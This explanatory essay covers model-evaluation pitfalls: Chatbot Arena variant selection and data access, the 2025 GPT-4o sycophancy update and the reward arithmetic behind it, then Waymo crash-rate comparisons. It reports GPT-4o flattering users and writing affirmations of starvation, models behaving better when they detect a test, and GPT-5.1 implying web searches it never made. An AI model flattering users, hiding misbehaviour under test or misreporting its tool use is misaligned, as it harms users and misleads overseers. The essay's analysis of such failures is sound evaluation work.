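Before releasing a model, a company usually has several variants that differ slightly in their training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many variants on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

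Each rating contains some luck, so if a company tests ten equally good variants and their ratings are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. A variant with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest rating would be about 17 points too high. In November 2026, a gain of 17 points would have moved the eighth-placed model up to third.

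Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, objected that the two confidence intervals overlap. They do, and the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, but this does not answer the criticism, because a company that may publish the higher of two scores gains from this kind of noise.

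The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the variants are equally good.

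LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. That is true of the part due to luck, but voters also really do like some variants more than others. If true ratings and luck each have a standard deviation of about 11 points, the highest score among ten variants will be about 24 points above the average. Only about half of that lead is luck and will disappear with new votes.

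LMArena considers the lasting half of this effect a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the variant that wins the most votes on the site may not be the best for other uses. A company choosing among 27 variants can fit its model quite closely to the tastes of Arena's voters without training on their votes.

### Who gets the data

Companies also receive the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

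To test how much such data help, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have responded. That objection is fair, but the result is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of question without improving much elsewhere.

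Some of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena said Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. But the researchers' figure was 8.9%, and it covered only models whose developers release more than the weights. Adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities. They suspect that only some developers knew the option existed, which is possible even if LMArena's account is true.

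Both sides had conflicts of interest. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator, now a company called Arena valued at $1.7 billion, takes money from the companies it ranks, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

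LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

By November 2026, the public version ranked 260th and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th. Newer models had pushed both down the list, but that cannot explain the 165-place gap between them, because the customised version had ranked next to Gemini. Voters evidently liked the customised version much more than the one Meta released.

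### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and bullet points. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site's researchers describe a correction for this. They added style to the rating model as though it were another competitor:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + γ × (style difference)

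The effect of style, γ, and the models' strengths are estimated together from the votes. For length, the style difference is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. Twenty extra words therefore produce a style difference of 0.33 (20/60) between answers of 20 and 40 words, but only 0.02 (20/1,020) between answers of 500 and 520 words.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The corrected ranking is now the default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

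The correction may also remove some real quality. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better, and the formula can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials of length and formatting. The correction also covers only features that someone thought to count, and flattery isn't one of them.

### The leaderboard in 2026

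On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes for text conversations. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the next model. Based on the scores, it should win about 51% of contests against the second-place model and only about 55% against the model in 15th place.

The order differs from that of coding benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best FrontierCode 2.0 score in Anthropic's comparison, was eighth. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 101st, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at their high reasoning settings, although models ranked so close together may be only a few rating points apart. According to its own description, the leaderboard is a guide to everyday chat, and these rankings are a reason not to use it for anything broader.

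Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require neither. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw any they haven't released. However, a score from private testing now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. If a company publishes a score before its model is generally available, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had wanted.

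When a company tests ten variants and picks the best, collecting new votes removes the luck from that variant's score. The written confirmation makes another case like Llama 4 less likely. Even with both measures, a company can still choose the variant that Arena's voters prefer.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records regular, smaller fixes. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people who seemed to vote arbitrarily. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, and it now corrects for both biases.

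In June 2026, Arena added a ranking of agents based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or correcting the agent. One of its measures initially tracked how often an agent fixed a mistake after a correction. An agent that made two mistakes and fixed one would have scored 50%, while an agent that made 20 and fixed 16 would have scored 80%, despite leaving four mistakes unfixed instead of one. Arena changed the measure in September to give credit for getting things right the first time.

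Arena has also trained AI models on its votes to predict which answers people would prefer, and uses them to rank other models automatically, according to its *Product Changelog*. Predicting approval takes so little computing that it can be done for millions of answers, which makes it tempting to use in training too. OpenAI's experience shows that this can go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them. It also agreed with people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and the model wrote them.

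By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the new version had done well on the company's fixed test sets. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release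 checks did not include a test for it. The company decided to release the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

### How ratings can teach flattery

In this stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and the training software gives each one a reward. The software then adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

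Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality, and 90% would approve. If approval has a weight of w in the reward and quality has the rest, the rewards are

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer has the higher reward when w is below 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody chose flattery as a goal. This can happen even when quality makes up more than half of the reward.

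The same arithmetic may explain why testing each change separately did not reveal the problem. OpenAI wrote that its changes had looked beneficial individually but may together have increased sycophancy by weakening the main signal that had kept it in check. If w starts at 0.3 and three changes each add 0.05, any one of them raises w to 0.35, where honesty still scores higher, but all three together raise it to 0.45, where flattery scores higher.

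Users' ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But approval is a proxy, and it became a worse one once the model was trained to increase it, as Goodhart's law predicts. The A/B test showed that users were pleased, but it could not reveal this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and try some versions first on volunteers. These changes would probably have caught the problem with this update. Catching a different fault that users enjoy, and that nobody has written a test for, would still depend on a tester noticing it and being believed.

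### What A/B tests establish and what they miss

Companies have good reason to run A/B tests, because fixed test sets are a poor guide to what customers will do. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compared 23 pairs of old and new models at the travel website Booking.com, first on stored data and then in randomised experiments with customers. The correlation between improvement on stored data and improvement in business results was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27. Twenty-three pairs are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship, but a strong one is very unlikely.

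A model trained to attract clicks, for instance, may learn to show people hotels very similar to the one they are looking at. They click on several to compare them, then find it harder to choose and don't book. A company that only checked how well its models predicted clicks would count this as progress.

Booking.com's experiments worked because a booking is close to what the company wants. An A/B test gives an unbiased estimate of how a change affects whatever the company measures, among the users in the test and while the test runs. OpenAI's test probably showed correctly that people liked the new version, at least at first, but OpenAI was wrong to treat this as evidence that the version was good for them.

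Harm that builds up slowly is hard to see in a short test. Someone whose chatbot tells them every day that their doubts about a friend are justified may not lose the friend for months. A company can keep a small random group on the old version for longer, but models change so often that it may have replaced both versions by the time it gets the result.

Rare harm is hard to detect even if it happens quickly. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm with the old version and two in 10,000 with the new one. Among 500 million users, the new version would harm 50,000 more people. If a test gives each version to 50,000 people, the expected counts are five and ten. The standard error of the difference is about √15, or 3.9, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The test would therefore give the company almost no information about the harm, although it would measure approval to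 within about half a percentage point if each person gave one rating and 80% of ratings were positive.

User ratings leave out some of the people a chatbot's responses affect. If a chatbot encourages someone to send an angry message to a colleague, the sender may give the response a thumbs-up, but the colleague can't rate it.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that is worried about a particular behaviour can use past conversations to test a new model for it. The company takes a random sample, removes names and other identifying details, and deletes the old model's last answer from each conversation. The new model writes a replacement, and another AI model checks it for the behaviour. Because the sample comes from ordinary use, the company can use the share of bad answers to estimate how often users would see them, without showing any to users.

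Suppose the new model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations and the company replays 10,000. The checking model catches nine of the ten bad answers but also flags 1% of the good ones, which adds about 100 false alarms. As with the sepsis alerts, most flags are wrong because the problem is rare, but here people have time to read all 109 or so flagged answers before the release. They would find nine real cases, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could easily be half of 0.1% or nearly twice it. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a rate of 0.1% means half a million bad answers a week.

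OpenAI described tests of this kind in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Through these tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched the web, a fault that nobody had written a test for.

The "evaluation awareness" in that title is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Much stronger models have appeared since.

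If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real conversations and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of them. The measured rate will be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.28%, less than a third of the true figure. Replayed conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because questions from real users contain the typing errors, missing details and changes of subject that test writers tend to leave out.

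Replay works less well for long conversations and for agents. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, and the user might have written different messages to a new model. An agent's old task may have included sending an email or changing a database. A company can't repeat those actions for a test, so it has to simulate the email system or the database, and the new model may detect from the simulation that it is being tested. Replay also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

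Privacy also limits the method. Removing names does not always hide who is speaking, since a description of an unusual illness in a small town may be enough to identify someone. Leaving out customers who have refused to let the company use their conversations skews the sample, and those customers may be the ones who discuss the most sensitive subjects, where bad answers do the most damage. Because the company can't publish the conversations, outsiders have to take its figures largely on trust.

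Arena offers a partial alternative. Since October 2026, it has published an Alignment Index, which uses agents' real sessions on its site to track unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. An outside organisation computes the figures and applies the same measures to every company's models. But people may not bring their medical records or their employer's accounts to a site for comparing AI models, so the index probably covers little of the work in which an unauthorised action would be most serious.

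## Robotaxis: crash rates against human drivers

Passenger ratings are a poor measure of robotaxi safety because most passengers never experience a crash. Crashes per mile are a better measure, and Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough without human drivers to allow a comparison with people. They have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and an independent study supports this. The size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate, and crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

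### Disengagement reports

Before robotaxis carried passengers, researchers tested parts of the software on perception benchmarks, which measure how well the software finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in recorded street scenes. Software can find every pedestrian in a recording and still drive badly, because nothing in a recording reacts to what the car does.

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their test mileage and their disengagements, when the software gives up control or a safety driver takes over. People often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why this was a mistake. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and ways of testing, and they differed in what they reported. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads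 and in simulation. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, one on quiet suburban roads with five disengagements and the other in a busy city centre with 50. The first has 20,000 miles per disengagement and the second 2,000, but both could be running the same software. The measure also penalises caution, because a safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble makes the company look worse than one who waits to see whether the software can handle the situation.

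### How many miles it takes

Crashes are closer to what matters, but the worst ones are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The arithmetic is the same as for Anthropic's unclaimed prize, with miles in place of hours and deaths in place of successes. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than people, it must drive n miles without a death, enough to make such a record only 5% likely at the human rate r:

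n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the minimum distance, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

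Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. It had reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in July. But 275 million miles are enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers only if nobody died, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

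A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, covers the earlier part of this record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's clean record up to 2024 is weak evidence that its cars are safer. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes. Waymo would need to have no more than one over that distance to provide good evidence that its cars do better.

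### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo's robotaxis have now been in enough injury crashes to compare their rate with that of human drivers. The company's latest peer-reviewed comparison, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. On its safety page, Waymo applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles its robotaxis have driven in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
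|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

The largest reduction in absolute terms was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. Waymo did least well in rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

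### Building the human baseline

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police count of human drivers' injury crashes by 0.68, which turns 100 reported crashes into 147. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

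Airbag crashes provide a check on the correction, because it is clear whether an airbag went off, while people may disagree about whether a sore neck is an injury. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes, which if anything favours human drivers, and its airbag crash rate is still 82% lower than theirs.

A comparison can also mislead if it counts human crashes by event but robotaxi crashes by vehicle. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. The police record one crash, which gives a rate of one per 200 miles, although each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but its crash rate would look twice as high.

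The choice of city affects the comparison most. Waymo's rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference in baselines accounts for almost all of the gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix.

### The insurers' study

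Teoh and colleagues made a different comparison, between the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA and human drivers' police-reported crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 this included scrapes that hardly anyone would report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 such crashes in the 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so at face value Waymo's crash rate was 83% higher.

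The three researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

This judgement is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had dismissed about 139 of 308 crashes by mistake. Across all companies, 16% of the dismissed crashes had some record of police involvement. If the researchers had kept that share of Waymo's dismissed crashes, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

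The study's results are much less favorable to Waymo in San Francisco, where it found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. It puts the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's baseline of 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's baseline reflects where its cars drive, including the densest districts.

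Waymo's method seems to better match where its cars drive, but the 90% reduction depends on that method. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below the lower human figure. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, because it counts minor injuries that people might not have reported. A cautious reader could treat a reduction of about half as the minimum for San Francisco and still conclude that the cars do better than people there.

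### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, which does not require mileage data. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). This is consistent with Waymo's figures, but differences in crash types cannot show whether automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

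Jang also found evidence that companies' descriptions of crashes may mislead. An AI model was used to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model's output matched in only seven. The companies' framing seems to have influenced the model's output. Human readers may be less easily influenced, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text.

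Critics also suspect that Waymo's cars drive in easier conditions. The cars did not use freeways during the insurers' study, and they operate where there is little snow. About 48% of their police-reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% for human drivers. However, 41% of those Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has the data on human mileage by speed limit or time of day needed to adjust for these differences.

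New cars crash less than old ones, so Waymo's low crash rate could partly reflect its newer fleet. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this using insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would need a different baseline.

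About half of Waymo's cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes, 28% of automated vehicles' crashes and 44% of those in which the automated vehicle had an occupant. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity between human drivers' and automated vehicles' crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. The fall in airbag crashes shows that the cars avoid crashes as well as carrying fewer people.

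Waymo's crash counts include the many crashes that are somebody else's fault. A robotaxi could still contribute to these by braking so sharply that the driver behind has no time to stop. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, though the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Sharp braking may cause some of these crashes, but apparently not enough to make them more common than usual. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

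Finally, Waymo keeps changing its software, so its total combines many versions. At the current crash rate, the fleet has two or three injury crashes in the 4 million miles it drives each week. If a new version doubled that rate, a month of driving would usually be enough to notice. But the fleet has had only one serious crash per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at its current mileage, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. The Swedish mammography trial had a similar wait for enough outcomes.

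None of this evidence covers robotaxis in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers. Cruise's crashed much more often, though they had driven less than a million miles without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

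### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been other incidents. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children get on and off buses, according to an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

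NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in which Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus and that no crash occurred. A test of the software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the remote worker made the mistake.

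In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The review is not a finding against the company. The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but the count alone cannot show whether it helped, because Waymo's weekly mileage had roughly doubled since the previous autumn. To judge that, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. It would also need the same figure for human drivers to say who behaves better around school buses.

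Two recalls in 2026 concerned other faults. NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted where the cars could drive while it worked on permanent fixes. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes any crashes caused by the freeway fault.

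A robotaxi can also do harm without a collision by blocking an ambulance. This may delay the patient's care by several minutes, and the delay won't appear in crash data. Waymo has designed its software to keep out of the way of emergency vehicles, but crash rates don't measure how well this works.

### Compliance data and safety claims

Regulators collect crash reports mainly to find defects. Lin and colleagues argue that such data can be accurate and useful for that purpose but unfit for comparing systems. They recommend starting with the claim someone wants to make, then checking whether the data match it in what they measure, how many opportunities for failure they cover, the conditions, and how the events were recorded.

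The claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same city streets passes this check reasonably well, because it specifies an outcome, a distance, a place and a comparison. The claim that Waymo's cars obey traffic law better than people do fails it, because crash reports leave out violations that don't cause a crash. A ranking of robotaxi companies would also fail, since most don't publish their mileage.

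Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a minor crash reportable, so a company's reports could have fallen by half that summer even if its cars drove exactly as before.

Lin and colleagues write that the company with the most complete data also has the most to gain from a good result. They would still let companies take part in evaluation, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where possible. Waymo partly does this by publishing its mileage by location and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can redo its calculations. They still have to trust the mileage figures, and Waymo could stop publishing them.

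Teoh and colleagues want every company to be required to report its mileage by month and location, and whether a person was supervising the car. They also want NHTSA to record injuries and crash types the way police do. Having three people read each description was manageable for the 977 incidents up to the end of 2024, but they consider it unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey accepts in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.
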